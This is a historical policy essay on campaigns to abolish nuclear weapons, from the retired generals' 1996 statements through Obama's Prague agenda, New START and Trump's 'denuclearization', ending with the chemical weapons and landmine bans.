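On 4 December 1996 Butler and General Andrew Goodpaster, a former NATO supreme commander, issued a joint statement in Washington. The next day 61 retired generals and admirals from 17 countries issued a longer one in London. Neither Butler nor Goodpaster appears among the American signatories of the London statement, though reports often merged the two statements. Disarmament Diplomacy's *Pro-Nuclear-Weapon-Abolition statements by Retired Generals & Admirals* (1996) reprints both texts and lists 19 Americans and 18 Russians among the 61.

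Both groups wanted nuclear weapons to be cut sharply, taken off alert and eventually eliminated. The London signatories called for the United States and Russia to cut their arsenals to 1,000 or 1,500 warheads each, and later for every nuclear power to go down to hundreds. They accepted that the nuclear powers would not agree to a fixed timetable for abolition. Butler and Goodpaster wrote that nobody could say "whether or when this final goal will prove feasible".

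In February 1997 a Senate subcommittee held a hearing on the issues the generals had raised. Goodpaster testified that eliminating all nuclear weapons was "still well beyond our grasp" (U.S. Senate, *The Future of Nuclear Deterrence*, 1997). He proposed reducing each country's arsenal to perhaps 100 or 200 weapons, and deciding whether to eliminate the rest only after governments had solved the practical problems.

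Walter Slocombe, the Pentagon's head of policy, answered for the government. He pointed out that the United States had already accepted the elimination of nuclear weapons as an ultimate aspiration, in Article VI of the Non-Proliferation Treaty and in a speech by President Clinton. He then listed the cuts the country had made, including a 90 percent reduction in short-range weapons, and said it would need nuclear weapons for the foreseeable future. The cuts were real, but he was also using the stated goal of elimination to legitimize keeping the weapons.

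Richard Perle, who had tried to stop Reagan's officials from planning for abolition, rejected the goal outright. In *The Future of Nuclear Deterrence*, Perle (1997) argued that inspectors could never find every hidden bomb in a country the size of Russia. He said other governments would therefore cheat, partly because each would expect the others to. He added that as the large arsenals disappeared, a handful of bombs would become more valuable to a country thinking of building them.

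Yet Perle also thought the American stockpile was larger than deterrence required and wanted to reduce it. He declined to endorse the generals' call for cuts because they based it on the view that zero was best. His testimony is a small example of the backlash that can follow from stating an unreachable goal, since it divided people who agreed on the next step. His refusal may not have hurt the generals much, because he had long been sceptical of arms control.

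In March 1997 Clinton and the Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, agreed in Helsinki to aim for 2,000 to 2,500 strategic warheads each in a future treaty. Arms Control Today reports that Butler counted this among the significant developments since the generals' statement. The agreement was progress towards what the generals had asked for, but they probably did not cause it. Slocombe had told the senators a month earlier that the American government was ready to negotiate further cuts once Russia ratified the START II treaty. The two governments never completed the new treaty.

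### Why former officials speak out

As a retired general, Butler spoke only for himself in 1996. A serving commander could hardly have said the same things, because deterrence requires opponents to believe that officers would carry out an order to launch. If the head of the nuclear forces called nuclear weapons "morally indefensible", as The Independent quotes the retired Butler doing, allies would ask whether American policy had changed, and the president would probably dismiss him.

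Some officials also change their minds slowly. In his *National Press Club Remarks* of 4 December, Butler (1996) described a "long and arduous intellectual journey" away from his support for nuclear deterrence. But an officer who stays silent in office can still help with interim steps. Butler commanded the United States' bombers when the country took them off alert in 1991, and he made no public appeal for zero nuclear weapons at the time.

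Critics reply that it is easy to endorse a difficult goal once someone else has to carry it out. Perle added that the generals were presenting political judgements as military expertise. An officer can know how to run a missile force without knowing whether governments will cheat on a treaty. This objection is fair, but it applies equally to generals who say the weapons are indispensable.

Perle also accused the second group's Russian signatories of hypocrisy. Two of them, Boris Gromov and Lev Rokhlin, held senior posts on committees of the Russian parliament, which had not ratified START II. They could have worked for that treaty, which was already on offer. Evangelista criticizes the four former American officials who in 2007 called for eliminating nuclear weapons, but for a different reason. In office they had treated American nuclear weapons as useful, and when they wrote their appeal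 they mainly worried that others might acquire such weapons.

The list of 61 names shows that some senior officers supported abolition, but not how many the organisers approached or how many disagreed. The signatories were probably not representative of retired generals.

### Whether hawks persuade

The argument for using generals as messengers is that people trust a hawk who recommends restraint. *Hawks, Doves, and Peace* (2019), by Michaela Mattes and Jessica Weeks, tested a version of this idea in survey experiments that compared Americans' reactions to hawkish and dovish presidents who pursued reconciliation with a foreign rival. The researchers assigned the descriptions of the president at random, so differences between the groups' answers could be attributed to the president's reputation. Respondents had more confidence in reconciliation when a hawk chose it, and the hawk's advantage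 remained whether or not the policy succeeded.

In *The Ratification Premium* (2018), Sarah Kreps, Elizabeth Saunders and Kenneth Schultz argued that a dovish president has to make larger concessions to get an arms control treaty ratified, such as spending more on defence to reassure sceptics. Kennedy's case fits this argument, because he promised the Senate more underground tests.

These experiments measure respondents' opinions of an imaginary president's decisions, which are weak evidence of how a senator would vote on a treaty. Neither study shows that an appeal has led a government to give up weapons. Both also concern presidents, who, unlike retired generals, can act on their views and be voted out for their mistakes.

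A general who calls for the abolition of nuclear weapons may also lose the reputation that made him persuasive. Mattes and Weeks found that people tend to see a hawk who seeks reconciliation as a moderate, and calling for abolition is a much bigger departure from hawkish views. Perle treated Butler's appeal as the distressed reaction of a man who had been put in charge of a "ludicrous strategy".

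## The 2007 appeal for a world free of nuclear weapons and Obama's Prague speech

On 4 January 2007 the Wall Street Journal published an article calling for a world free of nuclear weapons. The four men who wrote it, two Republicans and two Democrats, had spent much of their careers managing American nuclear policy. George Shultz had been Reagan's Secretary of State, Henry Kissinger had been Nixon's, and William Perry had been Clinton's Secretary of Defense. Sam Nunn had chaired the Senate Armed Services Committee.

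### What the four proposed

In the article, reprinted with its sequels in *Toward a World without Nuclear Weapons*, Shultz, Perry and colleagues argued that deterrence was becoming "increasingly hazardous and decreasingly effective". The United States and the Soviet Union had spent decades building safeguards against accidents and unauthorised launches, and new nuclear states would not have them. Terrorists with a bomb could not be deterred. North Korea had just tested a weapon, and Iran was refusing to stop enriching uranium. The article grew out of a conference that Shultz and the physicist Sidney Drell organised at Stanford to reconsider what Reagan and Gorbachev had discussed at Reykjavik.

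The four wanted the United States to persuade the other nuclear-armed governments to adopt zero as a joint goal. They also listed eight steps:

- give leaders more warning time before they must decide on a launch
- cut nuclear forces substantially in every country that has them
- eliminate short-range weapons designed for use near the front
- win the Senate's approval for the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty
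- guard all weapons and bomb-grade material to the highest standard
- bring uranium enrichment under control, while guaranteeing fuel for power stations
- stop producing fissile material for weapons
- work harder to settle the regional conflicts that lead countries to want the bomb

The four set no date for eliminating nuclear weapons. A government could take any of the steps they proposed without believing in abolition, and arms controllers had been proposing most of them for years. The four therefore had to explain what the goal would add. "Without the bold vision, the actions will not be perceived as fair or urgent," they wrote, and without the actions, people would not see the vision as realistic.

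The first half of that claim is the fairness argument for Article VI, that other countries cooperate more readily when the nuclear powers seem to be moving toward eliminating their own weapons. This argument depends less on whether zero can be reached than on whether other governments believe the nuclear powers intend to reach it. The second half of the claim explains how that intention could become believable, and it makes the goal depend on the steps that have been hardest to get through the US Senate.

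### The mountain and the later articles

Nunn liked to compare the goal to the top of a very tall mountain, and the four used the comparison in their second article, in January 2008. They acknowledged that nobody could see the summit from where the world stood, and that it was tempting to call it unreachable. They argued that staying put or continuing downhill was too dangerous, and that governments should climb to higher ground, where the summit might become visible.

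The mountain comparison clearly describes an unreachable goal as its endorsers saw it. They did not know a route and did not claim to. The comparison also allowed people to support the first steps without agreeing about the final goal. Brookings' *A Skeptic's Case for Nuclear Disarmament* (2016) accepts a version in which governments first move to a higher "base camp" of much deeper cuts and then see whether they can go on. It adds that the United States and its allies must be safe on the way there and should not commit to one route too early. The theory of second best casts doubt on an assumption climbers can usually make, that higher ground is closer to the top and no worse to stand on.

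The 2008 article dealt more with what Washington and Moscow could do immediately. The four wanted them to extend the inspection provisions of START I, which would expire in December 2009, and to discard Cold War plans for massive attacks. As a recent example of the danger, they cited an August 2007 incident in which a US Air Force plane carried six nuclear-armed cruise missiles across the country and nobody knew for 36 hours that the missiles were missing.

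In January 2010 Shultz, Perry, Kissinger and Nunn shifted their emphasis to maintaining the American deterrent. "How to Protect Our Nuclear Deterrent" asked for more money for the three American weapons laboratories, whose science and engineering budgets had fallen sharply over the previous five years. It said that national defence "will always take precedence over all other priorities", and that verifying disarmament would require the same expertise. In March 2011 they wrote that a world without nuclear weapons "will not simply be today's world minus nuclear weapons", conceding that some countries would keep relying on nuclear deterrence until their regional conflicts had been dealt with.

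The 2007 article had never proposed that the United States disarm alone, so the 2010 article was not necessarily a retreat. The timing of the 2010 article also suggests a practical purpose. Obama was about to finish a treaty that needed Republican votes, and two prominent Republicans were now saying that arms control and a well-funded arsenal should go together.

### From the article to Prague

The article attracted far more support than the retired generals' statements had in 1996. Shultz and colleagues named 14 other former secretaries of state, defence secretaries and national security advisers who broadly backed them, including James Baker and Colin Powell. Senior figures in 13 countries, most of them out of office, published similar articles. Kelleher (2019), in *Stability at Low Numbers*, credits the first article with reviving the debate and prompting many of these calls. Margaret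 Beckett, the British foreign secretary, took up the article's argument in June 2007, when she called for both a vision of a nuclear-free world and steps towards it. Perkovich and Acton (2009), in *Abolishing Nuclear Weapons*, also list the British and Indian prime ministers, Gordon Brown and Manmohan Singh, as supporters.

Thomas Schelling, whose work in the 1960s had helped turn strategists away from total disarmament, in 2009 called the four a "completely unexpected combination" and said they had provoked the first serious discussion of abolition since that decade. In *A world without nuclear weapons?*, Schelling (2009) noted that this time the nuclear policy professionals were taking part.

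Global Zero, an international campaign launched in Paris in December 2008, went further than the four by proposing to eliminate every nuclear weapon by 2030. It recruited former officials and celebrities, and a documentary, *Countdown to Zero*, followed in 2010. Carafano (2014) says in *Nuclear Zero Is Dead* that mainstream audiences stayed away from the film. The campaign had more influence on politicians. Former senator Chuck Hagel helped write a 2012 Global Zero report that proposed an American arsenal of 900 weapons, and Obama then chose him as Secretary of Defense. Republican senators used the report against Hagel at his confirmation hearing in 2013, and he played down its proposals. The Senate confirmed him, but having signed the report made it harder for him to argue for cuts in office.

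As a student in 1983, Obama wrote sympathetically about campus groups that opposed the arms race. In October 2007, as a presidential candidate, he committed himself to the goal of eliminating nuclear weapons. His Republican opponent, John McCain, said in May 2008 that he too shared Reagan's dream of a world without nuclear weapons, so both candidates had endorsed the goal before the election.

On 5 April 2009, a few hours after North Korea tested a long-range missile, Obama told a crowd in Prague that the United States was committed to seeking "the peace and security of a world without nuclear weapons". He added that this might not happen in his lifetime, and promised that the United States would keep a safe and effective arsenal for as long as such weapons existed. He also promised to negotiate a new treaty with Russia, pursue ratification of the test ban and secure vulnerable nuclear material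 around the world within four years.

Obama's programme closely resembles the four men's. The Department of Defense's *Assessing Nuclear Competitions in the 21st Century* (2010) says that the government adopted the goal "following the abolitionist sentiments" of the four and others. Ashton Carter, Rose Gottemoeller, Robert Einhorn and Michael McFaul all endorsed the 2008 article and then joined Obama's government, where Gottemoeller led the negotiations on the new treaty with Russia.

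Even so, the article probably did not cause most of the policy. START I was about to expire, so any president would have had to decide what to do about it. Clinton had signed the test ban in 1996, and the United States had been helping to secure Soviet nuclear material since the early 1990s under a programme that bears Nunn's name. The article more likely made it politically safer for a president to endorse zero. With Kissinger and Shultz already in favour, opponents would find it harder to call Obama naive for endorsing it, and a Republican candidate could endorse it too. Obama probably already believed in the goal, but the article also supplied an organised list of things to do.

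### What the Prague agenda achieved

The most detailed assessment comes from Brad Roberts, the Pentagon official who helped direct Obama's 2010 Nuclear Posture Review, the formal statement of American nuclear policy. His *On Creating the Conditions for Nuclear Disarmament* (2019) lists seven aims that the government considered ambitious but possible over two terms, and describes how each had turned out by 2016.

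| Aim | Position by 2016 |
|---|---|
| Replace START I, then agree deeper cuts with Russia | New START in force, but no talks on the second treaty |
| Start a strategic dialogue with China | Occasional talks, mostly unofficial |
| Roll back the North Korean and Iranian programmes | North Korea close to a usable force, Iran limited by an agreement |
| Rely less on nuclear weapons to defend allies | Some progress in north-east Asia, but many allies resisted going further |
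| Be able to say that nuclear weapons serve only to deter nuclear attack | Not done |
| Strengthen the NPT | A successful review in 2010 and better-guarded material, but no test ban |
| Rely less on nuclear weapons in American strategy | New guidance in 2013 that gave non-nuclear forces a larger role |

The posture review made the goal official policy but called it "a long-term effort, not the work of one administration". It narrowed the circumstances in which the United States might use nuclear weapons and planned for fewer types of weapon. The government also published the total size of its stockpile for the first time. But the review called deterring nuclear attack the "fundamental" purpose of the weapons, not the sole purpose, because officials still thought the weapons might deter a few non-nuclear threats. In January 2017, nine days before leaving office, Vice President Biden said that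 he and Obama believed deterring nuclear attack should be the sole purpose, but they left the policy unchanged. Roberts takes this to mean that their beliefs conflicted with the logic of their own policy.

Between 2010 and 2016, Obama and his partners held four summits on nuclear security. Governments arrived with specific promises, and several countries gave up all their bomb-grade uranium, including Ukraine in 2012. This reduced the danger whether or not nuclear weapons were ever abolished. Russia did not attend the last summit, in 2016. The goal of a world without nuclear weapons was probably not essential to the summits, since opponents of abolition also wanted to keep such material from terrorists.

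The 2010 NPT review is better evidence for the four men's claim about fairness. The 2005 review had failed after American officials disowned earlier disarmament promises. In 2010, a year after the Prague speech, the treaty's members agreed on a plan of action. The change in American attitude very likely helped, but the agreement did not last because the nuclear powers failed to carry out major parts of the plan.

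One of those parts was the test ban, which the Senate had rejected in 1999. Obama never asked for another vote. Roberts says that Republican opposition hardened in 2010 and 2011, partly because some campaigners were promoting the treaty as a step toward disarmament while the government was presenting it as good for American security. This is first-hand evidence of backlash against an interim step, but it is not enough to blame the goal for the treaty's failure. The 51 senators who voted against the treaty in 1999 did so before the 2007 article appeared and under a president who was not campaigning to eliminate nuclear weapons.

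### New START and the price of ratification

Obama and the Russian president, Dmitry Medvedev, signed New START in Prague on 8 April 2010. It limited each country to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads on 700 deployed missiles and bombers. The warhead limit was only about 9 percent below 1,700, the lower end of the range set by the 2002 Moscow Treaty. The treaty did not cover short-range weapons or warheads in storage. Its greater value was in its inspections and data exchanges, which the Moscow Treaty lacked and which had lapsed with START I. Roberts credits the treaty with bringing some predictability at a time of growing concern about Russia's new weapons.

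A treaty needs the votes of two-thirds of the senators present, or 67 if all 100 attend. Democrats and their allies held 58 seats at the end of 2010, so Obama needed at least nine Republicans to be safe. Senator Jon Kyl of Arizona led the Republicans who demanded more spending on nuclear weapons before ratification. In May the government promised $80 billion over ten years for the warhead laboratories and factories, and more than $100 billion for missiles, submarines and bombers. In November it raised the amount for the laboratories and factories to about $85 billion. On 22 December the Senate approved the treaty by 71 votes to 26, with 13 Republicans in favour and Kyl against.

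The government plainly promised part of this money to win votes for the treaty. The laboratories and factories were then receiving about $6.4 billion a year, or $64 billion over ten years at a constant rate, so the final promise was about $21 billion higher before inflation. The government added the last $5 billion while it was seeking those votes.

It is harder to say how much of the spending Obama promised to secure ratification was due to the goal of zero, but a comparison with the Moscow Treaty suggests that some of it was. The Senate approved that treaty by 95 votes to none in 2003, although it had no inspections, and George W. Bush did not have to promise a similar spending programme. Nobody suspected Bush of wanting to abolish nuclear weapons. Senators who thought Obama wanted to do so had reason to fear that New START was the first of several cuts, and to ask for guarantees. Kreps,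 Saunders and Schultz say that a dovish president has to make such extra concessions, which they call a premium.

But much of the money would probably have come anyway, because American warheads and the buildings that serviced them were getting old. A bipartisan commission led by Perry and another former defence secretary, James Schlesinger, had called for significant investment in 2009, and the four asked for the same before New START was signed. Party explains part of the difference between the two votes, since Bush was a Republican dealing with a friendlier Senate. The best estimate is that the goal somewhat increased the spending needed to win ratification, because it gave opponents a greater fear to bargain over, and that the condition of the arsenal explains most of the rest of the spending.

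The two sides also disagreed about whether Obama kept his promise to modernise the arsenal. Carafano says that Republicans supported New START because of that promise, and that Obama broke it by letting critical programmes fall behind schedule. Roberts replies in effect that Obama's government reconsidered the modernisation programme in its last year and decided to keep it. He calls this the hardest part of the record for supporters of the Prague goal to accept. Some projects were late, but the replacement of the missiles, submarines and bombers went ahead and has now outlasted New START.

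### Whether the goal helps with anything

The first prominent reply to the four came in the same newspaper in November 2007. John Deutch, the former CIA director and critic of Article VI, wrote it with Harold Brown, President Carter's defence secretary. *The Nuclear Disarmament Fantasy* (Brown and Deutch, 2007) argued that even "the aspirational goal" of zero was counterproductive. Both men favoured a much smaller stockpile and better protection of nuclear material, so they disagreed with the four mostly about the goal itself.

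Like other sceptics, they doubted that an American declaration about the distant future would change any country's reasons for wanting the bomb. They also thought the goal would distort decisions about other measures. For example, they believed a five-year renewable test ban might win over Congress, and perhaps India, Israel and Pakistan, but that people committed to abolition would be unlikely to accept such a compromise. Similarly, they thought officials deciding whether to build a new warhead should ask whether it would keep the arsenal reliable, not whether it fitted a nuclear-free future.

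The Federation of American Scientists' *A Rebuttal to Brown and Deutch Op-Ed in the Wall Street Journal* objects that Brown and Deutch treat the United States as an exception, assuming that other countries' weapons determine what America needs but that America's weapons have no influence on other countries. The rebuttal also questions what exactly nuclear weapons deter, and suggests that a dozen or so would be enough to deter a nuclear attack. It argues that China's advice to North Korea to stop its nuclear programme would carry more weight if China had already disarmed.

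In *What's Next?*, Perkovich and Acton give a better answer. They write that informed supporters of disarmament expect it mainly to make the large majority of NPT members more willing to help enforce the treaty, rather than to change the minds of North Korea's leaders. Studies of this link suggest a modest effect at most, and Obama's experience is consistent with that. His support for disarmament helped at the 2010 NPT review, and other governments supported tougher sanctions on Iran the same year, but North Korea continued to build weapons.

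Brown and Deutch were right about determined proliferators, and Roberts's account of the test ban supports part of their warning about confused reasons. Their claim that the goal had no diplomatic use was less convincing, because their own proposals for controlling nuclear fuel needed the consent of countries that objected to permanent inequality.

### Whether zero would be safe

Schelling asked why a world without nuclear weapons should be safer than one with a few, a question he thought almost everyone had skipped. He pointed out that the world had none in 1939, and that a war led people to invent them. After disarmament, a government could hide enough plutonium for a bomb in a refrigerator's freezer, and a responsible government would have to assume that others had done something similar.

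If two disarmed powers then came close to war, each would know that the other could rebuild its weapons in weeks, and each would fear finishing second. The first to have a few bombs could use them on the other's laboratories, or threaten to do so unless the other side surrendered. Both would therefore prepare in peacetime to rebuild quickly and to attack each other's facilities. Schelling concluded that this would be "a nervous world" in which every crisis would become a nuclear crisis.

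He made a similar point about the four's proposal to take weapons off alert. Separating warheads from their missiles gives an enemy more targets, since it could attack the missile, the warhead store or the road between them. Storing many warheads together also removes the protection gained by spreading them out.

Kim Holmes, then a vice president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, extends the argument to small arsenals in *How Barack Obama's Vision of a Nuclear-Free World Weakens America's Security* (2010). He says the situation is far less stable when one country has two or three weapons and its opponent has ten than when each has 1,000. He accepts some reductions but calls the road to zero "pure fantasy".

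Perkovich and Acton reply by quoting the historian Lawrence Freedman, who found it hard to believe that 60 years of restraint would continue for another 60. A tense world without nuclear weapons may be safer than a calm world that keeps them and eventually has a nuclear war. They also quote the Brazilian diplomat Achilles Zaluar, who suggested cutting arsenals from thousands of weapons to a few hundred and giving those a much smaller role. This would take at least a decade and bring many of the benefits of abolition without the risks of having no weapons at all.

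Nobody can settle by argument whether eliminating the last nuclear weapons would make war more or less likely. But Schelling objected to reaching zero, which doesn't imply that stating the goal does harm. He allowed that an abstract goal might help motivate reductions, and wondered whether some supporters intended it to do only that. If so, his objection would not apply to them, but they could be accused of not meaning what they said.

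Perkovich and Acton wanted governments to study these problems before anyone had to face them. In 2009 they observed that none of the five recognised nuclear powers employed anyone full time to work out how it could verifiably give up all its weapons. In their study they examined who would enforce a ban and whether states could keep the ability to rearm, and they found so many obstacles that some readers told them not to publish it. In *Is Exploring Abolition a Distraction or a Necessity?*, Perkovich and Acton (2010) accept that governments can take useful small steps without considering abolition. They also say that talk about abolition becomes counterproductive when nuclear powers hide behind secret technical objections or other countries use the subject to posture. On this view, Schelling's questions are a reason to do more work on abolition, which he himself had asked for.

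### Allies and deterrence

In *The Illogic of Zero* (2010), the French strategist Bruno Tertrais argued that endorsing the abolition of nuclear weapons could increase the danger long before the goal was reached. He wrote that countries under American protection, such as Japan and Turkey, might doubt that protection and reopen their own debates about acquiring nuclear weapons, and that good scientists and officers would avoid a profession that the president had promised to close down. He took the nuclear-armed missiles that the US Air Force lost track of in 2007 as a sign of what happens when a nuclear force is neglected. George Shultz, William Perry, Henry Kissinger and Sam Nunn had used the same incident to argue that the weapons themselves were too dangerous to rely on.

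Tertrais also expected abolitionists to raise hopes that nobody could meet, and the disappointment to give non-aligned countries an excuse to refuse tighter rules. Holmes feared that Obama had given Iran an excuse as well, by seeming to agree that American weapons were a reason for others to want their own.

Obama's government found that a significant number of allies in Europe and Asia opposed further unilateral cuts, and it gave up several ideas partly for that reason. These allies were worried, but they had enough influence to stop the measures that worried them most, and none of them has built a bomb. Allied opinion was divided, and former heads of government or foreign ministers from Germany, Poland, Norway and South Korea had signed articles in favour of eliminating nuclear weapons. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *U.S. Allies and the Politics of Abolishing Nuclear Weapons*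 argues that allies could make it politically possible for Washington to work towards abolition, because concern about protecting them shapes so much of the American debate.

Allied doubts about American protection have grown since then, but the goal of zero did not contribute. Albessard (2026) traces them mainly to fear of abandonment, which recent American policy has made worse, and argues that a larger arsenal would not remove that fear. This fits Knopf's finding that allies judge American protection more by their relationship with Washington than by the number of warheads.

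Holmes also predicted that Russia would use New START's preamble, which mentioned a relationship between offensive weapons and missile defences, to obstruct American defences against Iran. Russia complained about these defences constantly, but the United States kept building missile defences in Europe. When Russia suspended the treaty in 2023, its main reason was the war in Ukraine.

### Roberts on the conditions for disarmament

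Roberts thinks that Obama's administration chose the right conditions for disarmament but failed to bring them about. The posture review had said that countries could give up their weapons safely only after they had resolved the regional disputes that make states want them and stopped their spread. They would also need far more openness, reliable verification and enforcement strong enough to deter cheating. A 2010 Wall Street Journal article on the review, *The Dangerous Illusion of 'Nuclear Zero'*, said that American policy rested on "other-worldly assumptions". The review itself said that the conditions did not exist, so the dispute was over whether working towards them was worthwhile.

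By 2016 they were further away. Russia was violating the INF Treaty and had no interest in deeper cuts unless the United States dealt with its complaints about missile defence. It never took up an offer to reduce to 1,000 warheads each. Chinese officials were reluctant to talk at all. Roberts concludes that leaders in both countries saw nuclear weapons as uniquely useful for protecting their vital interests, and he finds no evidence that American restraint can press them to follow.

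That conclusion is hard to reconcile with the Nobel Committee's judgment in October 2009, quoted in the New Atlantis' *Why Not Nuclear Disarmament?*, that Obama's vision had "powerfully stimulated" disarmament negotiations. The committee wrote this six months after the speech, and Obama called his accomplishments slight when he accepted the prize that December.

Critics on the left blamed the government rather than the conditions. Steven Pifer of the Brookings Institution thought it had passed up chances for bolder steps, and Joseph Cirincione, a disarmament campaigner, blamed Pentagon officials who opposed the president's goals. Roberts calls such explanations simplistic and false. He says the State and Energy Departments were as opposed as the Pentagon to declaring that nuclear weapons served only to deter nuclear attack. He was defending his own work, but his account explains better than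 theirs why Russia and China did so little.

He also blames the Prague speech for some of the disappointment. Obama had promised both disarmament and continued deterrence, and listeners on each side noticed only the promise they liked. Campaigners then felt betrayed by policies Obama had announced from the start.

Roberts nevertheless wants the United States to keep zero as its long-term goal. He believes that the NPT could not function without it, and that democratic publics will not support nuclear deterrence for long if their leaders tell them the danger is permanent. Both reasons for stating the goal would hold even if it were never reached, and on his account its main practical use may be to keep the existing system going. He also recommends more study of how the UN could enforce disarmament, and of the new competition in space and cyber weapons.

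The first Trump administration took a similar position. In 2018 it reaffirmed the long-term goal and proposed a working group on the conditions for disarmament. Beatrice Fihn, who led the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons, dismissed the focus on conditions as a delaying tactic. South Africa objected that Article VI contains no conditions. This is correct about the text, but a government that feared its neighbours would still want the conditions met.

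### New START's end and Trump's "denuclearization"

New START was due to expire in February 2021. The first Trump administration would not extend it without bringing in China, which had a much smaller arsenal and refused. Biden and Putin then extended it for five years, the longest period it allowed, within two weeks of Biden taking office. Inspections had stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed, and Russia suspended its participation in 2023. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026, leaving no binding limit on either country's strategic forces.

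By then, Trump had been speaking in favour of "denuclearization" for a year. On 23 January 2025, three days into his second term, he told the World Economic Forum in Davos that he wanted it and thought it was possible with Russia and China. The next month he said the United States had no reason to build new nuclear weapons when it already had so many.

Trump's government, however, continued to replace the country's missiles, submarines and bombers, and began work on Golden Dome, a missile defence meant to protect the whole United States. In October 2025 Trump announced that he had ordered the Pentagon to test nuclear weapons on an equal basis with other countries, though his energy secretary said the planned tests would not involve nuclear explosions. Putin offered to keep to New START's limits for another year. Trump called this a good idea but did not make an agreement, and when the treaty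 expired he said he wanted a better one. At the NPT review that spring, American diplomats tried to remove support for the test ban from the final document.

Trump may sincerely dislike nuclear weapons, as Reagan did, but he has not said whether "denuclearization" means abolition or only large cuts, or offered a sequence of steps towards either. Golden Dome makes cuts harder to negotiate, because Russia and China will want more warheads if they expect the United States to intercept some of them. The four warned in 2007 that people would not take the vision seriously without the actions, and so far neither Moscow nor Beijing has had to respond to a detailed American proposal. A hawkish Republican could probably get an arms treaty through the Senate with fewer concessions than Obama made, but Trump has not negotiated one.

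## The bans on chemical weapons and landmines

Governments banned chemical weapons and antipersonnel landmines, which explode when a person steps on or touches them, sooner than many well-informed people expected. In 1984 few officials thought the Soviet Union would open its military sites to foreign inspectors. In 1994 President Clinton spoke only of the "eventual elimination" of landmines. By the end of 1997 a treaty banning chemical weapons was in force, and 122 countries had signed one banning landmines.

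### The American draft of 1984

The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use of chemical weapons but not their possession, and several governments reserved the right to retaliate with them. American and Soviet negotiators discussed a wider ban from 1977 to 1980 without success. On 18 April 1984 Vice President George H. W. Bush presented a complete draft treaty to the Conference on Disarmament, the 40-nation negotiating body in Geneva. He told delegates that chemical weapons look almost identical to ordinary ones, and that the plants making them are hard to distinguish from industrial plants. Under his "open invitation", governments would therefore let inspectors into any military or government-controlled site at short notice, a procedure negotiators call challenge inspection.

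The chief Soviet delegate, Viktor Issraelyan, formally rejected the draft a week later. The Christian Science Monitor's *News In Brief* (1984) quotes him calling the inspection terms "deliberately unacceptable" and a cover for American chemical rearmament. According to The Press' *U.S. plan magnifies checks* (1984), the Soviet news agency Tass objected that inspectors could enter every Soviet chemical works, because the state owned them all, but not most American ones, which were private.

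The evidence that the Americans wrote these terms to be refused is circumstantial. In 1986 the British foreign secretary, Geoffrey Howe, told his French counterpart that even Britain could not accept the inspection article, let alone the Soviet Union. According to an account of the missile talks in The Foreign Service Journal (2012), some of Reagan's officials wanted no agreement and so argued for "anywhere, anytime" inspections that were deliberately unrealistic, but that account does not cover chemical weapons.

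However, Reagan's secret order approving the draft, published as the White House's *U.S. Initiative to Ban Chemical Weapons* (1984), suggests he thought Moscow might accept it. He reasoned that a greater risk of detection would deter cheating. He also told officials to find ways of protecting sensitive sites unrelated to chemical weapons, a precaution they would hardly need if Moscow was certain to refuse.

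However, a serious offer to disarm would also make it easier for Reagan to defend his request for new chemical weapons, which Congress had been refusing to fund. The same order called for a strategy to keep that programme going until a ban took effect. The administration probably expected the offer to be refused at first, and some officials may have welcomed a refusal, but the claim that it designed the terms to fail remains unproven.

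### The Soviet acceptance and the American retreat

In *The Moral High Ground of Chemical Weapons Has Been a Loser* (1986), the Association of the United States Army, which lobbies for the army, judged that American attempts to get a chemical weapons treaty had failed and blamed the Soviet Union for refusing to discuss verification seriously. This described the previous ten years reasonably well, but it was out of date within months.

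In August 1987 the Soviet Union agreed to inspections of suspected sites on 48 hours' notice, with no right of refusal, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Blocking the Unthinkable*. The Federation of American Scientists reported that the Soviets had, "contrary to expectations", accepted all the major verification provisions of the 1984 draft. As with the zero option, Moscow had agreed to something many Americans expected it to refuse.

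The Soviet change went well beyond inspections. Until April 1987 the Soviet government denied having any chemical weapons. In October it let foreign delegations examine chemical shells and bombs at Shikhany, a depot on the Volga. In December it put its stockpile at about 50,000 tons, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Disclose Size of Chemical Arms Stockpile*.

Gorbachev had a practical reason to want a ban, because the United States resumed production of chemical weapons that same month after an 18-year halt. But Soviet leaders had wanted to prevent American production before and had still refused inspections. Gorbachev's policy of openness better explains why the Soviet Union now accepted them. The missile talks also made this easier. According to the National Security Archive (2019), his negotiators had surprised the Americans in those talks by accepting their March 1987 proposal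 for inspections at "any time and place".

Now the Americans had to consider foreign inspectors at their own secret sites. By early 1990, after a long review, Bush's government still had no detailed position on how challenge inspections should work. In July 1991 it joined Britain, Australia and Japan in proposing that governments be given more time to prepare and be allowed to limit what inspectors saw. Eisenhower's government had backed away from its own terms in much the same way in 1955, but this time the talks continued.

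The United States also hesitated to give up its last chemical weapons. In a June 1990 agreement, it promised to stop production, and the Soviet Union accepted that each side could keep a small reserve for the time being. The Los Angeles Times (1990) reported that Bush wanted to keep 2 percent of the American stockpile until every country able to make chemical weapons had joined a worldwide ban. He dropped this condition in May 1991, soon after the Gulf War, and promised that the United States would give up chemical retaliation once a treaty was in force.

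### The convention and its violations

Governments began signing the Chemical Weapons Convention in January 1993, and it came into force in April 1997. It bans its 193 member countries from developing, producing, possessing or using chemical weapons. Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) routinely visit declared sites, including private chemical plants.

A member can also request a challenge inspection anywhere in another member's territory. The host cannot refuse, but it can keep the inspectors outside the site's perimeter for up to 108 hours after they reach the country, and it can cover equipment unrelated to chemical weapons. These terms are weaker than Bush's original offer, though much stronger than anything the Soviet Union had accepted before 1987. No government requested a challenge inspection in the convention's first 25 years.

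Eight members declared stockpiles, totalling about 72,000 tonnes. Russia finished destroying its declared weapons in 2017 and the United States in July 2023, both after the final deadline of 2012. The convention was only partly responsible for this. Congress had ordered the destruction of the American weapons in the 1980s because they were obsolete and dangerous. But without a treaty, the United States would probably have replaced some of them, and the Soviet government would have had less reason to destroy its own.

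Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people and the United States threatened air strikes. It handed over about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, but international investigators later found that its air force had used sarin and chlorine after joining. Russia declared its stockpile destroyed only months before Britain accused it of poisoning the former spy Sergei Skripal with a nerve agent in Salisbury in 2018. Britain and the United States have since accused Russian forces of using a choking agent in Ukraine.

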